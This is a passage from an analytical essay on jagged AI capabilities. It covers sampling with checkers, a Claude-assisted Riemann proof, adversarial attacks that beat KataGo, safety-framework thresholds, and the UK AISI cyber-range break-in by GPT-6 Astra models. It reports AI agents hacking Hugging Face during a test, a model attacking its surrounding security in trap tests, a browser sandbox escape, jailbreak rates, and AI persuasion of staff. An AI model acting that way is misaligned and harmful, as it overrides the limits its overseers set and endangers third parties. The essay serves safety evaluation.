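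A specialist model can also do the step that the main model is bad at. Khoja and Hiscott report that the leading models of 2025 scored below most people on a visual IQ test, but 15 to 40 points higher, and above most people, when given the same puzzles as text. A second model that was good at describing pictures could therefore have closed much of that gap. This requires running two models and passing work between them. It fails if the description leaves out a detail that the puzzle depends on, because the main model can't check the picture for what is missing.

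### Many attempts and a checker

Suppose a system gets a step right half the time, its attempts are independent, and a reliable checker can identify the right answers. The chance that seven attempts all fail is 0.5⁷, or 0.8%, so with seven attempts the system completes the step 99.2% of the time. In the earlier chain with nine steps at 99.9% and one at 50%, this would raise the success rate for the whole job from 49.6% to 98.3%.

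Without a checker, the system has seven answers, about half of them right, so a random pick is still right only half the time. Choosing the most common answer helps if the right one recurs while the mistakes differ, but it works badly when right answers are rare. In an experiment in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a model answered each mathematics problem 10,000 times, and on many problems it found the correct answer, but only rarely.

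Most real checkers make mistakes. Programmers often use unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. As *Large Language Monkeys* notes, such tests are less thorough than proof checkers and can pass wrong programs or reject right ones. If a checker passes every right answer and a share ε of wrong ones, and the system is right with probability p on each attempt, then the chance that a passed answer is right is

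p / (p + (1 − p) × ε)

| Success per attempt | Attempts needed for a 99% chance, with a perfect checker | Share of passed answers that are right if 1% of wrong ones pass | The same if 10% of wrong ones pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 99% | 91% |
| 10% | 44 | 92% | 53% |
| 1% | 459 | 50% | 9% |

Further attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't improve the last two columns. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) concludes that an imperfect checker limits accuracy whatever the computing budget. On two sets of programming problems, weaker models produced more false passes, so no number of attempts would let them match a single attempt by a strong enough model. When the researchers counted the harm from wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

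The table also shows that an imperfect checker is least reliable where the system is weakest. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-examined answers that had passed a checker and found a larger share of false passes on problems that had needed more attempts. Language models that judged the same answers underestimated the checker's errors, so a second AI isn't a safe substitute for a good checker.

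Because attempts cost money, it matters how a system divides them among problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) tested a small model on 1,319 school mathematics problems with a perfect checker and a budget averaging one attempt per problem. The model solved 34% of the problems when it kept trying each one until it succeeded, and 81% when it moved on after a failure and returned to the unsolved problems later. With three times the budget, both methods solved at least 98%.

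All of this assumes that failures are independent, but a model that lacks the key idea for a problem will probably fail on the seventh attempt for the same reason as on the first.

### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues take a much less favourable view of such workarounds. They call it a "capability contortion" when a model uses its strengths to compensate for a profound weakness, and they warn that this can create "a brittle illusion of general capability". They therefore test for the underlying abilities and try to avoid tasks that a model could solve by compensating. They compare a mind to an engine, in which a few defective parts limit the horsepower however good the rest are.

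One of their examples is using very long prompts in place of long-term memory. This is expensive and can overload the model's attention, and they argue that it fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. Khoja and Hiscott similarly call it impractical over weeks or months. Both groups prefer changing the model itself, such as with an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights (the numbers set during training) as it gains experience.

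The other example is the use of search in place of recall, which Hendrycks and colleagues say hides two deficits. A model can't reliably retrieve facts it absorbed in training, and it has no store of private experience that it can keep updating. Search makes up for the first deficit fairly well but helps much less with the second, because it can only find what somebody has recorded. For example, a search engine would do little to help a new employee learn which of Toner's university contacts answers the phone.

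People also use notebooks and libraries, and nobody calls their memory an illusion. But a person who loses a notebook still remembers most of last month, while a model that loses its notes may remember none of it. The difference hardly matters for short tasks, since an employer who needs one good report has no reason to care whether the facts came from recall or search. The objection is stronger for long work, where the notes have to replace everything a person would have learned.

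### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a timeline from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Alpöge steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, and wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

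Alpöge's proof is formal, which means it is checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). The program Lean does this checking. The proof contains 17 million lines of Lean code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. One check covered the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results on which the main theorems depend (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

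A checker is almost indispensable at that scale. If each of those items had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, the chance that all of them were correct would be only about 23%. Human referees couldn't have done the checking instead, because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The project combined several workarounds. Alpöge provided the early direction, Lean made the work reliable, and Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, provided earlier results. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) concludes that current AI could not have found the proof alone and that AGI has not arrived, since an AGI wouldn't have needed a mathematician to guide it. Marcus, who also co-authored the ten-ability test, doubts that the achievement will carry over to fields such as medicine,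 where nothing like Lean exists.

Nobody has reported giving Claude the same problem without Alpöge, so it is unclear how much the work depended on human guidance. Guidance was probably more important for the Riemann hypothesis than for most of the results in the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026. According to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), OpenAI's models worked for an average of three hours on each result. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that counted 377 results in the release, most of them from a single prompt.

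Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Marcus and Yudkowsky draw opposite conclusions. Both link the success to checking, but they disagree about how much important work can be checked. Toner lists business strategy and event planning among the tasks that are hard to verify, and it may take years to find out whether a strategy has worked.

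Even a perfect proof checker can't verify that a formal statement is the one people meant to prove. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as well formed but that is false, because it allows all three numbers to be zero. In about 38 of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. The Riemann proof avoided this problem because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, and volunteers used two separate programs to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

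The case is good evidence that a system can do historic work despite a weakness, but it doesn't refute what Hendrycks and colleagues say about long projects. Alpöge remembered the plan throughout. The Lean files also recorded exactly what the pair had established, and a program could recheck every line. Few long projects produce such a record. For example, an employee who spends six weeks learning how to calm a difficult client has nothing comparable to hand over.

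### What to score

An evaluator could score the model alone, the model with its tools, or the whole team, including the people. The team of Alpöge, Claude and Lean has a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody knows how Claude would have done alone or with only Lean.

The term "superintelligence" describes the AI, so the AI's score should not include help from people. Counting that help would make the threshold far too easy to meet. A top expert can do whatever a machine does badly, so adding one to any machine raises its lowest score to expert level. The invented system's minimum would rise from 0.3 to 1.0, and a pocket calculator's minimum would also reach 1.0.

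The case for counting tools as part of the system is stronger. Bostrom's 1998 definition allowed a superintelligence to be a network of computers, and it would be odd to disqualify a system because its memory is on a separate disk. A reasonable rule would let the AI use any tools it can choose and operate by itself, with the same set-up for every task. If engineers built new scaffolding for each task, they would be supplying some of the judgment the test is meant to measure. Some tests should also last for weeks, so that an AI that takes notes instead of learning gets credit only if the notes work as well.

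For a risk estimate, the team is often the right thing to score, because someone who wants to cause harm will use whatever tools and helpers are available. The useful comparison is between what people can do with the model and what they can do without it. In the three-step job, the figures are 7.5 with the model and 1 without it, even though the system on its own fails a weakest-component test.

The human contribution still matters to the estimate because it limits how many people could do the same. Very few mathematicians could have done what Alpöge did. If a dangerous project required comparable expertise, few people could carry it out, whereas almost anyone could carry out one that needed only a single prompt.

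Attackers sometimes already have a reliable way to check a model's attempts, since a person trying to break into a computer usually finds out at once whether an attempt has worked. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would look harmless in a test that allowed one try. With 459 independent attempts, it would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the failures alerted the defenders first.

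If evaluators are worried that an AI will act against its operators' wishes, they should test it without willing human helpers, but with the tools it could reach and any people it could pay or deceive. They also have to allow for better tools after the test, since an adapter alone sharply raised GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score.

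## When an opponent can look for the weak point: superhuman Go programs

A workaround keeps a system's weak point from affecting the result, but an opponent who can find the weak point will exploit it. The best-documented case comes from the board game Go. Programs overtook the best human players around 2016, but in 2022 an amateur learned a way to beat one of the strongest programs almost every time.

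### How KataGo plays

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) quotes Lee calling such programs an "entity that cannot be defeated".

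KataGo, a free program from 2019, is stronger than AlphaGo. It learned mostly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Each step of the search is called a visit, and more visits make the program stronger. Even with no search, KataGo is competitive with top professionals. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo is much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits per move.

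### A program trained to win one match-up

Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It started from random play and faced frozen copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions and then later ones that searched more deeply. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so it did not pick up KataGo's style. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

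A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker won by luring KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, then trained a new attacker, which found a more serious weakness. Training the new attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
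|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The last two rows are based on so few games that the difference between them could be chance. Still, KataGo lost most of its games even at 10 million visits per move, about 2,400 times as much search as in the second row. At that setting, a single move takes over an hour on good home hardware.

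The attacker wins by building a small group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones, then surrounding that ring from outside. A person would see the danger and capture the small group before the ring fell. KataGo misjudges the ring as safe and typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

The attacker is otherwise a poor player. *Human games* describes how Tony Wang, a novice who worked on the project, convincingly beat the attacker. So KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and a novice beats the attacker. No single rating of playing strength can represent all three results, because a rating ranks the players in one order from best to worst.

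People could also learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. According to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*, Pelrine played moves in the corners as a distraction while closing the ring. Pelrine won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading programs.

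### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions where the trap was already under way. The updated program soon became almost immune to the original attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair and two others by training new attackers against each. None of these results covers the KataGo of late 2026.

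| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on trap positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Trained on trap positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| New type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

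In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from capturing back. The other three attacks were variations on the ring. Their differences in shape hardly matter to a human defender, but the programs' training did not carry over reliably from one shape to another.

The last repair tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network. Such a network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might have learned a local rule for judging groups that failed on large rings. Tseng and colleagues built a professional-level program around a vision transformer, a network without that local bias, and it lost to the ring attack too. Training the attacker took over four times as much compute as training the program. But the result makes self-play the more likely cause, since a program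 that plays only against itself may never benefit from building the ring.

The repairs did help. One attacker won 81% of its games against the program from the nine-round experiment at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any fixed attack also took little compute. During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defence, so a faster way to generate attacks might let a defender train against enough of them. But real opponents adapt. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes the same cycle for defences that screen the text that language-model agents read. In that cycle too, the attacker can always adapt last.

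### KataGo in 2026

The KataGo project moved its main training run to transformer networks in August 2026. Its update log lists no new fix for encircled groups, but it didn't list the December 2022 fix either. No one appears to have published an attack on the new networks, so nobody knows whether the encirclement attack still works. The 2024 transformer was still vulnerable to it, so the change of network alone is a poor reason to think the problem is gone.

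We can't tell from KataGo's official ratings whether it has a weak point that an opponent could exploit. The ratings come from more than two million games, all between KataGo networks. If every network shares a flaw and none exploits it, the flaw doesn't lower any network's rating.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo. He lost the first and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points, as Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수* (2026) reported. Shin had a two-stone head start because, as Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* explains, people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values two stones at about 17 points. In the second game, Shin chose an opening that filled much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points, so KataGo had won back about 12.5 points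 of his head start. Shin had five hours plus extra time for late moves, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move.

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, which overlooks Pelrine's win. The two faced different versions of the program under different conditions, but the difference in handicap is still instructive. Shin, the best player in the world, needed two extra stones to win by playing good Go, while Pelrine, an amateur who knew the program's flaw, could give KataGo nine stones and still win.

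### Why the average hardly moved

The fatal positions rarely arise in games between people, but a player can reliably create them deliberately. Suppose a program wins 99.9% of ordinary games but only 3% of games in which a ring appears. Suppose also that a ring appears by chance in one game in 10,000, but an opponent who knows how to create one can do so in 95% of games.

| Opponents who know the trick | Program's average win rate |
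|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 90.7% |
| All | 7.8% |

The program is the same in every row. If W(o) is its chance of beating opponent o, and p(o) is the share of its games against that opponent, then

average-case performance = Σ p(o) × W(o)

worst-case performance = the lowest W(o) among the opponents considered

An evaluator who draws opponents from the general public learns the first number and almost nothing about the second. A larger sample of ordinary games would not help much. Even a million games would contain only about 100 rings, and unless someone examined those losses separately, they would look like occasional ordinary losses.

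Worst-case performance resembles the weakest-component measure, but it takes a minimum over opponents instead of abilities. The two measures can differ because an opponent cannot exploit every weak ability. For example, a Go program that cannot explain its moves is a poor teacher, but no player can use that weakness to win a game.

### What the opponent needs

Wang and colleagues worked under favorable conditions. They could run KataGo's network on any position, although their method did not use its internal weights. They could play as many games as their computers allowed against a copy that never changed, with no penalty for losing. The rules of Go also gave the attacker every second move and did not let KataGo withdraw from a suspicious position.

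The developer of a very capable AI would start with even better access, since it has the weights and can run copies of the system, reset them and invent situations for them. Outsiders would have less access, but they might practise on an openly available model and hope the same attack worked on the target. Without further training, the attacking Go program won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. The attack transferred much better when used by people, who understood the idea and could adapt it.

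Repeated trials are harder to get outside a laboratory. If an AI were already acting against people's interests, a failed attempt to stop it could do damage and reveal the method. The AI might then change its behaviour, or its operator might change the model. The invented system's other weaknesses would last longer because it learns slowly from experience, where it scores 0.3. The same trick might keep working after a person would have learned to counter it. An opponent could also exploit the slow learning directly by changing tactics every few days.

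The condition people would most often lack is probably the freedom to choose the situation. An AI that can decide when to act, and on what problem, can stick to tasks it does well. If a system were very good at hacking but very bad at negotiation, its victims could not make it negotiate. People have the most control over the situation before they release a system, so that is the best time to search for its weak points, provided that it behaves in tests as it would elsewhere.

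Whether a weakness is reassuring also depends on who finds it, because a flaw that lets a developer stop a dangerous system could also let a criminal subvert a useful one. In *Scientific American*'s "Can AI Be Superhuman?", Adam Gleave, one of the leaders of the Go research, says that if researchers cannot fix such flaws in Go programs, there seems little chance of soon fixing "jailbreaks", the prompts that get chatbots to give out harmful information.

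### When the AI does the searching

People copied the ring from a program trained to find flaws in KataGo, so it shouldn't be read as a triumph of human insight over machines. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this flaw before the program found it. An AI could search for weak points in people with similar persistence.

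An AI trying to persuade people would have some of the same advantages. A widely used chatbot talks with millions of people and could try one approach on many of them. A trick that works on one person in 1,000 is nearly certain to work on at least one in a group of 10,000. That is enough if the AI can persuade any employee who has a password, but not if it has to persuade one particular judge.

People are also harder to attack because nobody can freeze a person, run thousands of copies and reset them after each failure. Victims remember what happened, discuss it and warn others. An AI could practise on a simulated person instead, but the simulation would have to be accurate. The Go attacker treated its novice opponent, Wang, as KataGo at its lowest search setting, and lost. The Go experiments are therefore good evidence that machine search can find hidden flaws in programs, but they are not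 direct evidence that it can find them in people.

The Shin match does suggest one human weak point. 羊城晚报 reports that when KataGo starts a fight or leaves a vulnerable group undefended, human opponents almost always assume it has an answer ready. This affects their nerves and strategy, and they mostly avoid fights as a result. A program can therefore gain an advantage from its superhuman reputation that its calculations may not justify, and KataGo would have done so in exactly the ring positions it got wrong.

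### Was KataGo superhuman?

Gleave's team now calls these programs "typically superhuman". David Wu, who first developed KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". The title of one forum post reflects a stricter standard, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*.

Tseng and colleagues call a system "human-robust" if its worst performance is better than a person's average. In their test, an observer who knows everything can hand any of the system's decisions to a person of ordinary skill, and the system fails if that person would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. KataGo and all the repaired programs failed, because an amateur can avoid these traps virtually every time. The test is sensible for deciding whether a system can replace a human, because it detects new ways to fail, but it is too strict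 for deciding who plays better Go. If the same rule were applied to people, a world champion would fail whenever a program could take over and win a game the champion would have lost.

Considering every possible opponent would be stricter still. No computer can play perfectly, so every program must lose to some sequence of moves. Tseng and colleagues propose drawing a line based on how much computing power it takes to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. A copy of a program beats the original half the time, so winning half the games never requires more computing power than training the program itself. For the May 2024 version of KataGo at 65,536 visits, it required at most 9% as much, and possibly less, because nobody can rule out a more efficient attack.

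KataGo was superhuman against opponents who played Go as people then played it, including every professional. But even before 2022, an amateur taught the right strategy could have beaten it, although nobody knew this. A claim that a program is "superhuman" therefore needs to state which opponents it covers and the limits on their knowledge, preparation time and computing power. The KataGo of December 2026 is superhuman against people who play ordinary Go without a head start, but it is unknown whether a newly trained attacker could beat it.

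## Dangerous abilities taken one at a time

A Go player can steer KataGo into the positions it handles worst, but the victims of a cyberattack can rarely steer the attacker toward its weaknesses, because the attacker chooses which abilities to use. AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out what the companies will do as their models become more dangerous, therefore disregard most of a model's abilities and set a separate threshold for each dangerous one. Crossing any one of these thresholds is enough to require new safeguards.

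Neither an average nor a floor would reliably identify systems with dangerous abilities. A specialist AI might score 2.5 for hacking, 2.0 for software and 0.1 each for mathematics, persuasion and learning from experience. Its average would be 0.96, just below expert level, and its floor would be 0.1, but its weakness in mathematics would not protect a company whose network it attacked. Conversely, if the invented system from the earlier sections scored 0.5 for hacking instead of 2.5, it would lose its most obviously dangerous ability, but its average would still be a superhuman 1.5.

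A weakness makes an attack less harmful only if the attack depends on the weak ability. Every weakness lowers a system's average score, including those that don't affect the attack.

### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical for hacking if it can either find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

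The table compares this framework with those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The threshold descriptions paraphrase the 2025 versions, except for OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking.

| Framework | Biological threshold | Hacking threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Meaningful help for novices in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Safeguards before release |
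| OpenAI, Critical | Helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or making one without human involvement | Either of the two conditions above | Safeguards during development too |
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using a weapon | No formal threshold | At least "ASL-3" protections |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help for groups with low or moderate resources to add severe expected harm | Enough help with major attacks to add severe expected harm | Tighter security for the model's weights, and a reviewed argument before release that the risk is acceptable |

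Most of these thresholds measure what people can do with a model's help, so the human baseline is the person being helped. A model that adds nothing to an expert virologist's knowledge could still cross a biological threshold by helping a science graduate, and there are far more science graduates than expert virologists. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking instead applies to what the AI can do by itself.

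In May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in its Responsible Scaling Policy to match more closely the threat it was worried about. It has used version 3.4 of the policy since July. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 version, explains that the company commits to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. These protections include classifiers, programs that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content. The policy also recommends that every developer whose model reaches certain thresholds make a convincing case that the risk of a catastrophe will not rise much. Anthropic has promised to work towards this but has not committed to it unconditionally.

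In 2025, Anthropic treated hacking as an ability to keep investigating. The policy changes listed in its August *Risk Report* (2026) don't include a threshold for hacking. Two companies could therefore find the same hacking ability in their models but have different formal obligations.

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of test results for the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical threshold for hacking. It paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws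 in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

A developer that acts because it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability reverses the burden of proof. In the Metaculus question about weakly general AI, a system with a missing test result does not qualify, whereas at OpenAI in August, missing evidence of safety was enough to trigger controls. This approach will sometimes delay a harmless model, but waiting for the tests to finish can mean developing a dangerous one under weak security.

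Safeguards don't change the underlying ability, so a company has to judge separately whether they are good enough. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, if attempts were independent, a user who made ten such requests would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one through. OpenAI adds classifiers and monitoring for this reason, so the real chance should be lower.

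### Dangerous systems that fall short of AGI

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives an early list of six "cognitive superpowers", abilities that could each matter strategically. They are intelligence amplification (improving one's own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Hacking, for example, could let an AI steal money and computing power or escape from a confined computer, and social manipulation could let it talk people into helping.

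Bostrom expected a full superintelligence to have all six superpowers, and was unsure whether a more limited system could have some for long without gaining the others. Building a machine with even one of them seemed to him to require solving most of AI. The models of 2026 are some evidence against this. Astra is far better at hacking than at doing ordinary office work unaided, though its hacking may still be well short of what Bostrom meant by a superpower.

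Hendrycks and colleagues make the separation explicit. Their paper reserves the term AGI for systems with full marks on ten abilities, but it also names several types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. Three of them are directly dangerous:

- Pandemic AI can engineer and produce new, infectious and virulent pathogens that could cause a pandemic.
- Cyberwarfare AI can design and execute sophisticated, multi-stage campaigns against critical infrastructure, such as power grids and financial systems.
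- Self-Sustaining AI can operate by itself indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't use their own AGI score to measure danger. GPT-5 lost points for rhythm and musical judgment, which it wouldn't need to attack a power grid. Its zero for long-term memory storage matters less for a cyberattack that takes one night, but it could matter a great deal for Self-Sustaining AI, because a system that runs for years will meet many problems it has to remember.

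These definitions are also harder to meet than some of the companies' thresholds. Pandemic AI has to produce the pathogen, whereas a model can reach OpenAI's High level for biology by giving a novice meaningful help. OpenAI announced stronger biological safeguards in June 2025, when its models were only approaching that level. A government that waited for Pandemic AI before acting would start much later than OpenAI did.

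### The Zero Energy test

The best recent evidence of a dangerous ability developing ahead of the others comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models breaking into AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network has three separate parts, for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators,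 and software that watches each machine for signs of attack. AISI planted a weak path for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in this one.

Each model started without a login for the network, on a computer that could reach it. Its task was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network by recovering the hash (a scrambled form) of the administrator's password. AISI gave the models no further guidance.

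| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company, Claude Mythos Preview, had done so only in April.

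GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck. If its true success rate on this network were 78%, it would succeed in all twelve runs only about 5% of the time. But repeated runs on one network don't show how well it would do on another.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results describe their abilities and not what an ordinary user could get them to do.
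- No human or AI team responded to the intrusion. In a real company, 15 hours would give defenders a fair chance to notice it.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models impersonate machines inside the network. They could therefore reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials, because it worked badly inside the simulation. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
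- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services.

The router mistake matters because it removed a stage of the attack. The absence of defenders probably matters more, since avoiding detection is a large part of a real intrusion and this test hardly measured it. But the models had no human help, and AISI thinks human guidance, a larger budget or better scaffolding could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

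AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The results fit the threshold's second condition fairly well, because the target was hardened, the models invented new techniques, and nobody told them how to proceed. The first condition requires attacks on "many" real systems, so OpenAI's findings in browsers and operating systems are more relevant to it than a single simulated network.

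The same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 65% on Epoch AI's office tasks in November but met the employee standard on none of them. A manager would have good reason not to replace a researcher with Astra, and still have good reason to worry about network security. Astra may be better at hacking than at research partly because it is easier to check whether a break-in worked than whether a research report is right.

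### Threats that need several abilities

Morris and colleagues make the main objection to judging a system's danger by its strongest ability. Catastrophic acts usually require several abilities together, so a system with very uneven abilities may be a specialist that cannot carry out a plan spanning many fields. It would depend on people to fill the gaps, and those people would probably also supervise it. They say such a system "arguably" poses a lower risk of acting beyond human control than one with even abilities, but they want researchers to test this.

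The argument applies only to an AI acting alone. Someone who wants to cause harm would willingly make up for the AI's weaknesses, and Morris and colleagues accept that jaggedness can increase the risk of misuse and accidents. They describe a "Golem Problem", in which a system with superb coding or scientific skills but little common sense pursues a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences.

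Unauthorised action on a smaller scale may not need broad ability either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then designed trap tests to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when its assigned task was very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of its public version, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Astra is the better hacker, so a threshold based on ability would rank it as more dangerous, but it behaved more safely in these tests. To estimate the risk from an AI acting alone, evaluators need to know how capable it is and how it behaves in tests, and they need some reason to believe that it behaves the same way outside them.

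The objection suggests a better rule than simply taking the peak. For each threat, an evaluator lists the abilities it needs and takes the lowest of their scores, after allowing for workarounds. The overall danger is the highest result across all the threats:

danger = max over threats t of [ min over abilities a needed for t of s(a) ]

Here s(a) is the system's score for ability a. Under this rule, a weakness offers no reassurance about a threat that can succeed without the weak ability. The invented system, before any workarounds, gets these results:

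| Threat | Abilities needed | Lowest score among them |
|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | Software, hacking | 2.5 |
| Large-scale online fraud | Software, persuasion | 1.2 |
| Long campaign for power | All five | 0.3 |

The system's danger score is 2.5, because of network intrusion. Its weakness at learning from experience, where it scores 0.3, reduces the danger of the campaign for power but not of intrusion. Mathematics, its strongest ability, doesn't determine any of the three results.

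A "single-capability threshold" usually combines several abilities. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking by meeting either of two conditions, but the first requires it to find flaws and build working attacks on them, across many hardened systems and without human help.

Workarounds can change the results sharply. If good note-taking raised the invented system's effective learning score to 0.8, its score for the campaign for power would also rise to 0.8. If a willing expert did the learning instead, that score would rise to 1.0, so misuse and an AI acting alone need separate scores.

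The rule still needs a separate cut-off for each threat, because some threats are much worse than others. Suppose a government sets the cut-off at 2.0 for network intrusion, which companies can often recover from, and at 0.5 for a campaign for power, which might be irreversible. The invented system then scores 125% of the first cut-off and 60% of the second. With its notes, it reaches 160% of the second, and the campaign becomes the more urgent problem even though its raw score is still much lower than intrusion's.

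Taking only the worst threat also ignores how risks add up. Three independent threats that each have a 4% chance of causing a disaster have a combined chance of 11.5%, yet all three would pass if the limit were 5% for any one threat. A company that uses the rule to decide when it needs safeguards would still have to add up the remaining risks before releasing the model. Measurement error can also distort the result, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high and the lowest too low. The two errors may partly cancel here, but not reliably.

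### Which abilities a threat needs

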